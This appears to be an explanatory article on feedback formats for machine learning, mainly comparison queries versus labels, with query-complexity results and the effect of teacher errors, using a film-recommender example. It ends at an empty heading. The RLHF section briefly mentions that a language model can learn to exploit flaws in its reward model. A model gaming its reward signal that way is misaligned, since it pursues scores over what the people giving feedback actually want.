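# Richer human feedback than yes-or-no labels: what it saves in learning and how it withstands teacher error

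## What can a teacher tell a learning system besides yes or no?

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine learning methods in which a system learns what to aim for from people's judgments rather than from a fixed formula. The person who gives the judgments is the teacher, and the system that uses them is the learner. Many experiments replace the person with a program, called a simulated teacher, which is cheap to run, does not tire, and need not make the mistakes a person makes.

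The simplest question a learning system can ask a teacher is which of two classes an example belongs to. This is called a label query. Suppose a person is teaching a film recommender. It names films, she answers "liked" or "disliked" for each, and it has to find a rule from her answers that sorts the films she has not judged yet. Her answers are quick to give and easy to process, but they leave out most of what she knows, such as how much she liked a film and why. A designer can ask her for other kinds of answer, called feedback formats, that convey more of this. How many examples or questions each format saves depends partly on mathematics and partly on how people behave when they answer.

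### The formats

A comparison query asks which of two films she preferred. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) assumes that every film x has a hidden value f(x), positive if she likes the film and negative if she does not. A label query asks for the sign of f(x), and a comparison query asks whether f(x₂) is at least f(x₁). If one film has the value 10 and another 1,000, both get the label "liked", and only a comparison shows that she prefers the second. A comparison does not show whether she liked either film, since she may prefer one to the other and have hated both.

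A ranking puts several films in order, so ranking five films gives the learner ten pairwise comparisons. Ranking also takes more mental effort, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as the drawback of getting more information. A score rates one film on a scale, say from one to five. Scores are hard to keep consistent because the teacher has to mean the same thing by "four" from one evening to the next, whereas in a comparison the other film serves as the reference point.

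A graded preference is a comparison that includes a degree, such as "slightly better" or "much better". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic. The eight-point scale has an even number of steps, so it doesn't allow ties. Anthropic reduced the eight-point answers to A-or-B choices before training on them, which discarded the degree of preference.

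In all of these the teacher evaluates, but she can also correct the learner's output or demonstrate what she wants. In the correction format that the computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta describes in *Towards a theory of interactive learning*, the learner shows a small piece of its current guess, and the teacher either accepts it or fixes part of it. The recommender might show six films, each marked "you will like this" or "you won't", and she changes one mark. In a demonstration she produces the desired result herself, perhaps a complete programme for a film evening, which is more work. For language models, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement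 Learning*, also expect demonstrations to vary more when the same person gives them twice, because she picks from an enormous range of possible behavior.

An explanation gives a reason along with the label, such as "disliked, because of the violence". Because it identifies a feature and not just a film, one explanation can apply to hundreds of films the teacher has never seen. Free text, such as "like the old westerns, but with fewer gunfights", has no set form, so some procedure must turn it into a signal the learner can use. A crude procedure loses most of the content. For example, Metz and colleagues mention a sentiment classifier that maps each remark to −1, 0 or +1, which would discard what the remark says about westerns and gunfights.

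Few studies compare many of these formats using feedback from people. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six types, from ratings to descriptions, but simulates the feedback with an existing expert model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that so many studies test new methods on simulated teachers because interfaces, delays and unreliable answers make human feedback awkward to collect.

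### Counting examples and questions

Measuring what a feedback format saves requires specifying what the learner may do and what to count. A passive learner learns only from a random batch of labeled examples. An active learner chooses which examples from an unlabeled pool to ask about. An online learner receives examples one at a time, in any order, and must predict each label before seeing the correct one.

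Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given confidence. Query complexity is the number of questions the teacher must answer for the learner to reach that same target. The usual measure for online learning is the mistake bound, the largest number of wrong predictions the learner can make, whatever the order of the examples. Many of the theorems assume the realizable setting, in which some rule in the learner's class agrees with everything the teacher says.

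A small example shows how much these counts can differ. Suppose the film teacher likes every film released on or after a certain date and none released before it. The learner knows that her taste follows this rule but does not know the date. It has 1,023 films in order of release, so the cutoff can fall in 1,024 places.

An active learner first asks about the 512th of the 1,023 films. If she likes it, she likes every later film, and only the 511 earlier ones are still in doubt. If she dislikes it, she dislikes every earlier film, and only the 511 later ones are in doubt. The learner then asks about the middle of what is left. Each answer halves the number of possible cutoffs, which starts at 1,024, or 2¹⁰, so ten labels settle all the films. For n films, the search takes about log₂ n labels. Kane and colleagues give log₂ n + 2 for a slightly harder version in which the learner does not know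 at which end the liked films lie, and so begins by asking about both ends. No series of yes-or-no questions can guarantee finding the cutoff with fewer than ten answers here, because k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ cutoffs.

A passive learner gets the labels in random order. To be certain about every film, it needs the labels of the films just above and just below the cutoff, and getting both takes about 683 labels on average.

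If the learner is allowed to misjudge a fraction ε of films, and to fail altogether with probability δ, the passive sample complexity is of the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the learner's class of rules is, and it equals 1 for the cutoff rule. The active learner has the same sample complexity because it needs just as many films in its pool, but it needs labels for only about the logarithm of that number. The online learner gets a similar result by always predicting what the majority of the remaining cutoffs imply. Every wrong prediction then rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes on the 1,023 films in any order.

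A small change to the problem can eliminate the active learner's saving in labels. Suppose her taste depends on both release date and running time, so that a straight line through the plane separates the films she likes from those she dislikes. A rule like this, which splits space with a flat boundary, is called a halfspace. In the worst case, an active learner that can ask only for labels must now ask about essentially every film, a result Kane and colleagues recall from earlier work. With comparison queries, the number of queries is again logarithmic in the plane, and under further conditions in higher dimensions too.

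The ten-question search also depends heavily on the realizable setting, in which some cutoff date fits all her answers. If she dislikes one recent film because of its lead actor, no cutoff date fits, but the search will keep halving as if one did. Kane and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a human teacher can apply only fairly simple rules, so a fairly simple class should contain hers. That seems reasonable for sorting invoices but more doubtful for taste in films.

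### Why more possible answers need not mean more learning

The usefulness of a feedback format depends on what the question is about as well as on how many answers it allows. A label has two possible answers and can carry at most one bit of information, while a ten-point score can carry up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A comparison also has at most one bit, but in the plane it cuts the number of questions from nearly one per film to the logarithm of the number of films. On the line of release dates, if her liking simply grows with the date, a comparison adds no information because the learner already knows which of any two films she prefers.

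A learner allowed to ask any yes-or-no question could halve the set of remaining rules each time, so the number of answers it needed would grow only logarithmically with the size of any finite set of rules. But the teacher would face impractical questions such as "Is your taste one of the following five hundred rules?" Kane and colleagues cite experiments by Lang and Baum from 1992 as evidence that learners allowed too wide a range of queries can do badly in practice, and they choose comparisons because people can answer them.

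Even answers in the same format can differ greatly in how much a learner can infer from them. A toy example from Dasgupta can be adapted to the film teacher. Suppose she likes films of every age, but the recommender starts by assuming she likes none. It shows her nine films picked at random, all marked "you won't like this", and she corrects one. The recommender concludes that she likes that film and everything newer. Correcting the oldest of the nine settles about nine tenths of the catalogue on average, while correcting the newest takes her the same amount of work and settles about one tenth.

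People who rate a film twice often give it different ratings, and a finer scale leaves more room for inconsistency. In *How Many Bits Per Rating*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) measured how much information a rating carries despite these errors. Nobody can directly observe a person's underlying preference, so they took pairs of ratings that the same person gave the same film at different times and computed their mutual information, which is how much knowing one rating reduces uncertainty about the other. This is a lower bound on what one rating reveals about the preference, provided the preference hasn't changed and the errors in the two ratings are independent. On existing data from human raters, the information nearly doubled from 0.423 bits on a two-point scale to 0.825 on a six-point scale, but was no higher on a ten-point scale, at 0.813.

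In *Rating*, Sparling and Sen surveyed 348 people and found that finer scales took longer to use, from 3.12 seconds per film with a "like" button to 5.13 with a 100-point slider. Kluver and colleagues combined such timings with their own figures to estimate that the two-point scale yields 0.108 bits per second and the ten-point scale 0.188, so the finer scale provides much more information per second even though answers take longer. The estimate is rough because the times and the ratings come from different studies. It also counts every bit equally, although a bit about a film is useless if the learner could already predict the rating.

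### Kinds of error

Errors are random if each answer's chance of being wrong does not depend on the other answers, so asking several times and taking the majority helps. Adversarial noise is a limited number of errors that fall where they do the most harm. Theorists assume it when they want a guarantee that holds even in the worst case. A systematic error is wrong in the same direction every time, so repeating the question produces the same mistake.

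The effect of a wrong answer can depend on when it comes. In the cutoff search, a wrong answer to the first question sends the search into the wrong half of the catalogue, and no later answer brings it back. Errors can also be systematic, and recommenders can cause them. *Is seeing believing?* found that users tended to rate films toward the prediction on the screen, whether or not it was accurate. A recommender that shows its predictions while it collects ratings therefore gets some of its own mistakes back as feedback.

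### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of comparisons today. Lambert describes the standard three-step recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train a language model on demonstrations, roughly 10,000 examples of good answers to instructions. People then compare the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons (on 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT) to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model answers further prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because the reward model predicts people's judgments imperfectly and the language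 model can learn to exploit its flaws. RLHF is now one of several stages in training language models, alongside training on problems whose answers a program can check.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a teacher prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

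P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and β is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably the teacher picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 she chooses at random. Leaving β out of the formula is equivalent to setting it to 1. At that value, she picks the better option 73% of the time when the rewards differ by one point, and 95% of the time when they differ by three. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

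The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding five points to every film's reward changes none of its predictions. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of the rewards. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero that separates liked films from disliked ones. Comparisons of language model answers have the same limitation. Lambert notes that the answer a person picks may only be the less wrong of two wrong answers.

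The formula also assumes that teachers' mistakes are random and most common when the two options are close. Some human mistakes are systematic. Metz and colleagues list a bias toward long or expert-sounding output among the known problems with feedback on language models. If teachers consistently favor longer answers, the fitted reward model will give those answers higher scores.

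## How many questions do comparisons save?

Comparison queries save many questions when two features decide the film teacher's taste. With three or more features, they may save nothing in the worst case, but they again save many questions under fairly mild conditions on the data. These results all assume that the teacher answers every question correctly.

### Why labels alone fail in the plane

When the films are again plotted by release date and running time, with a straight line between those she likes and those she dislikes, the hardest case for a learner that can ask only for labels is a set of films that lie on a circle. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004), proved that the learner may then have to ask about every film. A straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the rest, so she may like every film, or every film but one, and that one could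 be any of them. The learner can't rule out that she dislikes a particular film until it has asked about that film. With 1,023 films on the circle, she may have to give 1,023 labels, while ten were enough to find a cutoff date.

The problem remains even when the learner is allowed some error. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), divides the circle into 1/ε slices, each holding a fraction ε of the films, and supposes that the teacher labels the films in one slice differently from all the others. To have an even chance of finding that slice, a learner has to ask about films in roughly half the slices. A passive learner needs a number of labels of the same order, so choosing the questions gains almost nothing.

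The number of labels needed depends on how unevenly her taste divides the films. If she dislikes a quarter of them, a few random questions are enough to find one film she likes and one she dislikes, and two binary searches around the circle then find where the line crosses it. That takes about log(1/ε) labels. Averaged over all the ways a line can divide n points on a circle, the number of labels is also logarithmic in n. Rules that pick out a small minority need the most labels, because the learner has to find a member of that minority by chance before it can search for the boundary.

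Hanneke and Yang showed in 2015 exactly which classes of rules have this problem, and *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) restates their result. Whether a class has the problem depends on its star number. This is the size of the largest set of points for which the class contains some rule and, for each point, another rule that labels that point differently but agrees with the first on the rest of the set. The number of labels grows like log(1/ε) if the star number is finite, and at least like 1/ε if it is infinite, as it is for half-planes.

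One solution is to let the learner invent films. Wang and Dughmi note that half-planes become easy once the learner may ask about any point in the plane, since it can then search for the line directly. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, report that with d features, about d log n such questions are enough, ignoring smaller factors. But the teacher may not be able to say whether she would like a film that nobody has made. Black, Larsen and colleagues instead use only real examples and restrict the rule. If the boundary can face in only D known directions, the learner needs on the order of D + log n labels. This covers a teacher who judges films by just one of the d features when the learner doesn't know which one.

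### The algorithm for two features

Kane and colleagues leave the rule unrestricted and add comparison queries. They assume that the teacher's liking for a film is a linear function f of its features plus a constant, so that f is zero on the boundary line and grows steadily with distance from it. Labels require only that the boundary be straight, but comparisons also require the teacher's preferences to follow distance from it. A teacher who likes all recent films, but likes the short ones among them best, would meet the first condition but not the second.

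Their algorithm repeats the following steps until it has labeled every film.

1. Pick 30 films at random from those whose labels are still unknown.
2. Ask for the labels of all 30.
3. Use comparisons to find q, the film she likes least among those she likes, and v, the film she dislikes least among those she dislikes. These are the sampled films nearest the line on either side. Finding them takes at most 30 comparisons.
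4. Draw the convex hull of the liked films, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them. The film q is one of its corners, and two edges run from q to neighboring corners p and r. Extend these edges beyond p and r to get a cone with its tip at q. Do the same for the disliked films, with the tip at v.
5. Mark every film in the first cone as liked and every film in the second as disliked.

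The cone is safe because every point x in it has the form q + a(p − q) + b(r − q), with a and b at least zero. Since f is linear apart from a constant,

f(x) = f(q) + a(f(p) − f(q)) + b(f(r) − f(q)).

She likes p and r at least as much as q, so both brackets are zero or more and f(x) is at least f(q). She likes q, so she must like x too. Labels alone justify this conclusion only inside the hull, and the hull of points on a circle contains no other point of the circle. Comparisons let the learner extend the hull into an unbounded cone.

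On average, each round leaves less than a fifth of the unasked films unsettled. If a 31st film were drawn along with the 30, at most six of the 31 would determine the two cones of the whole group: the two tips and the far ends of the four edges. If the 31st film is not one of these six, the other 30 give the same cones and it lies inside one of them, so the learner can label it without asking. Because all 31 films are drawn at random, the chance that the 31st is among the six is at most 6/31, or about 19%.

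The number of films still in doubt shrinks by a constant factor each round, so the number of rounds grows with log n. With a million films, the expected number in doubt is below one after nine rounds, which take at most 540 questions. The circle also becomes easy to learn. If she likes all 1,023 films on it, only p, q and r matter, and a round leaves about a tenth of the films in doubt, those next to q. After two rounds about six remain, and the learner can ask about those directly, for a total of about 125 questions.

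### Inference dimension

Kane and colleagues generalize the step in which the learner labels a film without asking about it. The inference dimension of a class of rules is the smallest number k such that, for any k points and any rule in the class, the label of at least one point follows from the answers to label and comparison queries about the others.

For a cutoff on a line, k is 3, and labels alone are enough. If the first and last of three films have the same label, the middle one has it too. If they differ, the middle film shares a label with one of them, and that film's label follows from the other two. For half-planes, k is at most 7. Any seven films include four with the same label. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, its label follows from theirs. Otherwise the four form a quadrilateral. The corner opposite the one nearest the boundary lies in the nearest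 corner's cone, so its label follows too. The exact value of k for half-planes is 5.

When k is finite, the learner can sample 4k points at a time, ask for their labels and sort each class by comparisons, which takes on the order of k log k queries. If one more random point is added, at least one of the 4k + 1 labels follows from the other points. The same holds for the rest after that point is set aside, as long as at least k points remain. The learner could thus infer at least 3k + 1 of the 4k + 1 labels from the other points. The extra point is equally likely to be any of the 4k + 1, so its label can be inferred with probability at least three quarters. Each round therefore settles at least three quarters of the remaining points on average, and the whole task takes O(k log k log n) queries in expectation. O means "at most a constant times", and Ω means "at least a constant times".

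The inference dimension also gives a lower bound on the number of questions. If it is greater than k, there is a set of k points in which no point's label follows from answers about the others. Each question involves at most two points, so a learner that asks fewer than k/2 questions never asks about at least one point and can't know its label. The learner therefore needs Ω(k) questions.

Together the two bounds imply that the worst-case number of queries for a class grows either with log(1/ε) or at least as fast as 1/ε, and never at a rate in between, such as 1/√ε. To reach error ε, a learner needs a pool whose size is roughly proportional to 1/ε. If the inference dimension k is finite, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of that size. If k is infinite, then for every ε the learner needs Ω(1/ε) queries when the data fall evenly on some set of about 1/ε points. Lowering the error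 from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand doubles log(1/ε) but multiplies 1/ε by a hundred. With label queries alone, the inference dimension becomes the star number, so Hanneke and Yang's result is a special case.

### Three features or more

A third feature, such as a film's budget, can make comparisons worthless. Kane and colleagues construct n points in three dimensions and n + 1 halfspaces. One halfspace gives every point the same label, and each of the others changes the label of a single point, as on the circle. All n + 1 boundaries also put the points in the same order of distance. Kane and colleagues ensure this by making each point's value larger than the previous one's by a huge factor, so switching halfspaces changes the values but not their order. The learner therefore knows in advance how any comparison between two points with the same label will come out. It can find the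 point with the different label only by asking a question that involves that point, and it needs at least n/2 questions to cover every point.

The inference dimension of halfspaces is therefore infinite in three or more dimensions, and the worst case requires Ω(n) queries. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) instead lets the learner ask about a whole region at once, for example "Do you like every film in this region?" In the plane, two lines can divide any set of films into four parts of about equal size, and the boundary of her taste can't pass through all four. The learner can ask whether she likes everything in each part and whether she dislikes everything in it, and so learn her opinion of about a quarter of the films with at most eight questions. For any class of VC dimension d, O(d log n) region questions are enough. The number of questions understates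 the effort, though, since a person might have to think through hundreds of films to answer one of them.

Comparisons remain useful in higher dimensions if the data avoid the extreme spacing of the bad example. Kane and colleagues prove this under either of two conditions. The first is that each point can be described in a bounded number of bits, for instance because each of the d features is a whole number between 0 and N. Suppose the films she likes, ranked from least to most liked, are x₁ to xₘ, and call the change from each film to the next a step. The steps have 2ᵐ⁻¹ subsets, but because the features are bounded whole numbers, the subsets' sums can take at most (2mN + 1)ᵈ values. Once m is large enough, two different subsets must have the same sum. Rearranging that equation gives one of the films as x₁ plus a combination of earlier steps, each taken zero, one or two times. Since no step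 lowers her liking, she must like that film at least as much as x₁, and the learner need not ask about it. The inference dimension is O(d log(Nd)), and the number of queries is roughly d log N log n.

The second condition concerns the margin, or how close the films come to the boundary. Let η be the strength of her weakest opinion divided by the strength of her strongest. The inference dimension is then at most 10d log(d + 1) log(2/η). The condition is mild because η appears only inside a logarithm. Even if her weakest opinion is a millionth as strong as her strongest, log₂(2/η) is only about 21. Kane and colleagues show that the dependence on d is unavoidable by giving n points in n + 1 dimensions that have a large margin but still require Ω(n) queries.

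The bit-length result is most striking when every feature is yes-or-no. Suppose she adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each of N features, such as gunfights or subtitles, and likes a film if its total reaches a threshold. The 2ᴺ possible combinations of features are the corners of an N-dimensional cube. A flat boundary can separate any one corner from the rest, so a learner that uses only labels may have to query all 2ᴺ. With comparisons, O(N² log N) queries are enough on average. No set of yes-or-no questions could do much better, because there are about 2 to the power of a multiple of N² such rules to tell apart.

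For 30 features, N² is 900, compared with more than a billion labels, but the 900 leaves out constants and logarithms. With the explicit constants in the theorems, the guarantee is about 1.6 million questions, still less than one six-hundredth of the number of labels. For ten features, the guarantee is about 120,000 questions, far more than the 1,024 labels that would settle every combination directly. A real learner might need many fewer questions than this, but the theorem establishes how the number of questions grows and doesn't guarantee a saving on small problems. It also doesn't provide a fast program, because a straightforward version has to check each of the 2ᴺ combinations, and Kane and colleagues leave open whether a faster one exists.

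### Typical data instead of the worst case

*The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2020) places two conditions on where the data usually fall instead of on every point. The first limits the chance that a point lies more than dα from the center to at most c₁/α, so few points lie very far out. The second limits the chance that a point lies within α of any given flat boundary to at most c₂α, so no thin slab of space holds many points. Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and the conditions need to hold only after some stretching or shifting of the data. Bell-curve data satisfy both, as do data spread evenly over any convex shape. Data with whole-number features, which the bit-length theorem covers, can break the second condition, since a slab of almost no thickness may contain every film from a single year.

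To use these conditions, Hopkins and colleagues define average inference dimension, a function g(n) that bounds the chance that a random sample of n points contains no point whose label follows from the others. Their proof removes the third of the sample nearest the boundary and the third farthest from it. With high probability, the middle third has a large enough ratio η for the margin theorem to apply, so at least one of its labels follows from the rest. For a fixed number of features d, g(n) falls as fast as 2^(−cn²), where c is a positive constant. A typical sample of n points therefore has an inference dimension of only about d log d log n, even though the inference dimension of halfspaces is infinite.

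They also give a simpler algorithm for bell-curve data and the wider family of log-concave distributions. It builds on an earlier finding that labels alone work well when the boundary passes through the center of such data, because the two classes are then about equal in size. Comparisons reduce the general problem to this easier one, because the constant in f cancels when the learner subtracts f(y) from f(x). Asking whether the teacher prefers x to y is therefore the same as asking for the label of x − y under a boundary through the origin. The learner uses comparisons to find the direction of the boundary, then uses labels in a binary search to find its position along that direction. This takes about d log(1/ε) queries in total, close to the minimum for yes-or-no questions of any kind.

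A learner that can ask only for labels may save little even on favorable data. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) shows that on bell-curve data, such a learner with a pool of m examples still needs about d/(ε log m) labels for some boundaries away from the center. To improve much on passive learning's d/ε, it would need a pool exponentially large in the number of features. The comparison algorithm needs a pool that grows only polynomially with 1/ε.

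Hopkins and colleagues also study a learner that must never be wrong but may say "I don't know". Its error ε is the share of cases it declines to answer. The table gives their results for data spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, leaving out constants and smaller factors. Except for d/ε, the labels-only bounds also leave out factors that depend on d.

| Learner | Labels only | Labels and comparisons |
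|---|---|---|
| May be wrong, random examples | d/ε | at least 1/ε |
| May be wrong, chooses its questions | at least (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) | d log(1/ε) |
| May say "I don't know", random examples | (1/ε)^((d+1)/2) | at most d/ε |
| May say "I don't know", chooses its questions | at least (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) | at most d log²(1/ε) |

A learner that may be wrong needs both comparisons and the freedom to choose its questions. If it can choose its questions but gets only labels, it must search many small caps at the edge of the ball, any of which might hold the films she dislikes. Comparisons on random examples aren't enough either, because the learner can't detect such a cap until an example falls inside it.

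The learner that may say "I don't know" benefits from comparisons even when its examples are random. With labels alone, it can be certain only about points inside the convex hull of examples with the same label, and in high dimensions the hull of a random sample from a ball leaves out most of the ball. In ten dimensions, halving the share of unanswered cases multiplies the lower bound on label queries by about 23. Comparisons reduce the number of random examples needed to roughly d/ε, where d is the dimension and ε is the share of unanswered cases. This is about as many as an ordinary passive learner uses, and with a modest number of extra queries the learner can also identify which of its predictions are certain.

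Hopkins and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher that always answered correctly, averaging 500 trials for each setting. They drew up to 1,024 points from a three-dimensional ball and placed the boundary so that it just touched the ball, which is a hard case for labels. As points were added, the number of queries grew far more slowly with comparisons than with labels alone. For 256 points, the number of queries with comparisons rose almost in proportion to the number of dimensions. The experiment confirms the growth rates only for ideal answers on ideal data.

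### The cost of assuming perfect answers

The algorithm for the plane relies most on the comparisons that a person is most likely to get wrong. To find q, the teacher has to choose among films she barely likes, which differ only slightly in value. Kane and colleagues give the example of two films with values 1.001 and 1.0001, and their proof works only if she ranks even these correctly. If she names the wrong film as q, one edge of the cone may point toward the line, and the extended cone can cross it. The learner will then mark films she dislikes as liked. It treats those labels as certain, so it never asks about them again.

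Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect teacher is unrealistic and that a few maliciously placed errors could badly corrupt the inferences. A related paper, *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020), extends the approach to certain kinds of random error by letting the learner be almost, rather than perfectly, reliable.

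## What happens to the savings when some comparisons are wrong?

Algorithms built for an unreliable teacher avoid the cone method's sensitivity to wrong comparisons and still save most of the labels. But they often need about as many questions in total, counting both labels and comparisons, as a learner that uses only labels. And some of their guarantees hold only if the comparisons are almost always right.

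### One wrong comparison

Suppose the teacher likes films longer than 90 minutes, and likes them more the longer they are, regardless of release date. The learner samples three films the teacher likes, a 1990 film of 100 minutes, a 2000 film of 110 minutes and a 1980 film of 130 minutes. The teacher should name the 100-minute film as the one she likes least, but she likes the two shortest almost equally and mistakenly names the 110-minute one.

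The learner puts the tip of its cone at the 110-minute film and draws one edge through the 100-minute film. This edge drops ten minutes for every ten years further back, reaching 90 minutes in 1980 and 80 minutes in 1970. The learner therefore marks an 80-minute film from 1970 as liked, although she dislikes it. For 1960 it mislabels every film between 70 and 90 minutes, and this range widens by a minute for each earlier year.

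People can also contradict themselves. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) allows for two kinds of contradiction but doesn't measure how common either is. A teacher's answer may depend on which film the question names first. Her answers may also be intransitive, as when she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No hidden value f can fit such a cycle, because f(A) would have to be greater than itself.

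### Sorting first, labeling afterwards

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, ADGAC (Active Data Generation with Adversarial Comparisons), uses comparisons only to put the films in a rough order. With 1,000 films and a target error of 5%, it works as follows.

1. Sort the films by quicksort. This means picking one film at random, comparing all the others with it, putting those she likes less on one side and those she likes more on the other, and then repeating the process within each side. To deal with answers that depend on the wording, choose at random which film to name first.
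2. Cut the sorted list into 40 groups of 25 films.
3. Go to the middle group, ask for the labels of a few films picked at random from it, and take the majority. If the majority is "liked", continue with this group and those below it, and otherwise with those above it. Halve the remaining groups in this way until only one is left.
4. Mark all films above that group as liked and all films below it as disliked. Give the group itself the majority label of the films sampled from it.

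Quicksort always produces an order, even when the teacher's answers form a cycle. Xu and colleagues rely on a result by Ailon and Mohri that, on average, quicksort misorders as many pairs of one liked and one disliked film as the teacher would if the learner asked her about every such pair. If two groups each contained a substantial mix of liked and disliked films, they would produce more misordered pairs than this allows. So at most one group is badly mixed, and in the others a majority vote can give the right label despite a few misplaced films and a few wrong labels.

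The search visits at most six groups. If 15 labels per group are enough, the learner needs at most 90 labels instead of 1,000. But quicksort takes about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort a list of this length, so the method saves effort only if a comparison takes less than about a twelfth of the effort of a label. Xu and colleagues have such cases in mind. Labeling a new material may require synthesizing and testing it, while an expert can quickly say which of two recipes looks more promising.

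### Results beside label-only learning

An active learner can avoid sorting everything by running ADGAC in rounds. In each round, it draws new films and consults the set of rules that might still be right. It sets aside the films on which all these rules agree, uses ADGAC to label the rest, and drops the rules that contradict too many of the labels.

The number of films the learner must sort depends on the disagreement coefficient θ. To define it, we take all the rules that differ from the best one on at most a share r of the films, then divide the share of films on which any of these rules disagree by r. The largest possible value of this ratio is θ. For a cutoff date, θ is at most 2, because the cutoff can move by a share r in either direction. On the circle of films, θ is about 1/ε if the teacher likes everything, because each rule can change a different small slice, and together these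 slices cover the whole circle.

Xu and colleagues analyze two kinds of error in the labels. Under adversarial noise, at most a small multiple of ε of the labels are wrong. Under Tsybakov noise, labels can become less reliable near the boundary, where the teacher may be close to guessing. Formally, there are constants μ > 0 and κ ≥ 1 such that every rule h in the class satisfies

err(h) − err(h\*) ≥ μ · P(h ≠ h\*)^κ.

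Here h\* is the best possible rule, err is the share of the teacher's noisy labels that a rule gets wrong, and P(h ≠ h\*) is the share of films on which the two rules differ. A rule that differs from the best one must therefore make noticeably more mistakes. When κ = 1, a case also called Massart noise, every label is right with probability clearly above one half. A larger κ allows more films on which the teacher's label is close to a coin flip. If κ is 1.5, for instance, the share of films whose probability of being labelled "liked" is within t of one half is at most proportional to t².

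The table gives the results for any class of VC dimension d, leaving out logarithmic factors and constants.

| Errors in labels | Learner | Labels | Total questions | Comparison error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, of order ε | Labels only | dθ | dθ | – |
| Adversarial, of order ε | ADGAC | 1 | dθ | ε² |
| Tsybakov | Labels only | dθ(1/ε)^(2κ−2) | dθ(1/ε)^(2κ−2) | – |
| Tsybakov | ADGAC | (1/ε)^(2κ−2) | θ(1/ε)^(2κ−2) + dθ | ε^(2κ) |

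With ADGAC, the number of labels no longer grows with the complexity of the class of classifiers, because it uses labels only to find one cutoff in a sorted list. Xu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can use substantially fewer labels than theirs, because comparisons can't locate that cutoff.

Under adversarial noise, the total number of questions stays at dθ. On the circle, this is about d/ε, as many as a passive learner needs. The cone method, without noise, needs only about log(1/ε). Under Tsybakov noise, the total falls because the ADGAC bound adds two terms that the label-only bound multiplies. With d = 10, κ = 1.5 and a target error of 5%, the label-only bound is 200θ and the ADGAC bound is 30θ.

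Comparisons can also reduce the number of questions that fast algorithms need. For log-concave data and a boundary through the center, the earlier label-only method that runs in reasonable time under adversarial noise needs about d² labels. The ADGAC version is also fast and needs about d questions in total. Under Tsybakov noise, *Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2023) gives a fast label-only algorithm whose bound is about d/ε⁴ when κ is 1.5. ADGAC's corresponding bound is about d + 1/ε.

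### The price of order ε²

These guarantees require very accurate comparisons. For a target error of 5%, ε² is 0.25%, so only about one comparison in 400 can be wrong, ignoring constant factors. Under Tsybakov noise with κ = 1.5, the limit is ε³, or one in 8,000.

A small comparison error can cause a much larger classification error when the mistakes all fall near the boundary. Suppose the teacher ranks 1,000 films correctly, except that she alternates the 50 she barely likes with the 50 she barely dislikes. She gets about half of the 2,500 pairs between those two sets wrong, which is about 1,250 mistakes among 499,500 possible pairs, or 0.25%. But even the best cutoff misjudges about 50 films, or 5%. Xu and colleagues prove that a comparison error of ε² can always force a classification error of ε in this way if the learner uses labels only to choose a cutoff. A learner that used more labels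 near the boundary might tolerate more comparison error.

The limit is less strict than it looks in one respect, because Xu and colleagues count a comparison as wrong only if the two films have different true labels and she prefers the disliked one. Mistakes between two films she likes don't count. If she likes half of all films, about half of all pairs have different labels, and she may get 0.5% of those wrong. If she likes a tenth of all films, she may get 1.4% of the pairs with different labels wrong. An error rate measured over all pairs is therefore not directly comparable with this limit.

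In other respects the limit is stricter. A teacher who likes half of all films and gets every kind of pair wrong 10% of the time has an error of 5% by this definition, twenty times the limit. The error rate the guarantee allows also shrinks in proportion to δ, the permitted chance of failure, and the proof contains large constants. With δ at 5%, the proof for adversarial noise covers only about one wrong pair in 18 million. The proof is loose, so the algorithm may well work with many more errors.

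When the errors are random, the learner can improve the comparisons before using them. Xu and colleagues suggest first learning to predict which of two films she prefers, then sorting the films by those predictions. If every comparison is right with a probability clearly above one half, the extra accuracy increases the number of questions by only logarithmic factors. If comparisons of similar films are close to coin flips, the increase can be much larger. With κ = 1.5 for the comparisons, reducing the error to 0.25% multiplies the number of questions by about 400. The method also assumes that her true preferences belong to a class simple enough to learn.

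### Making inference safe again

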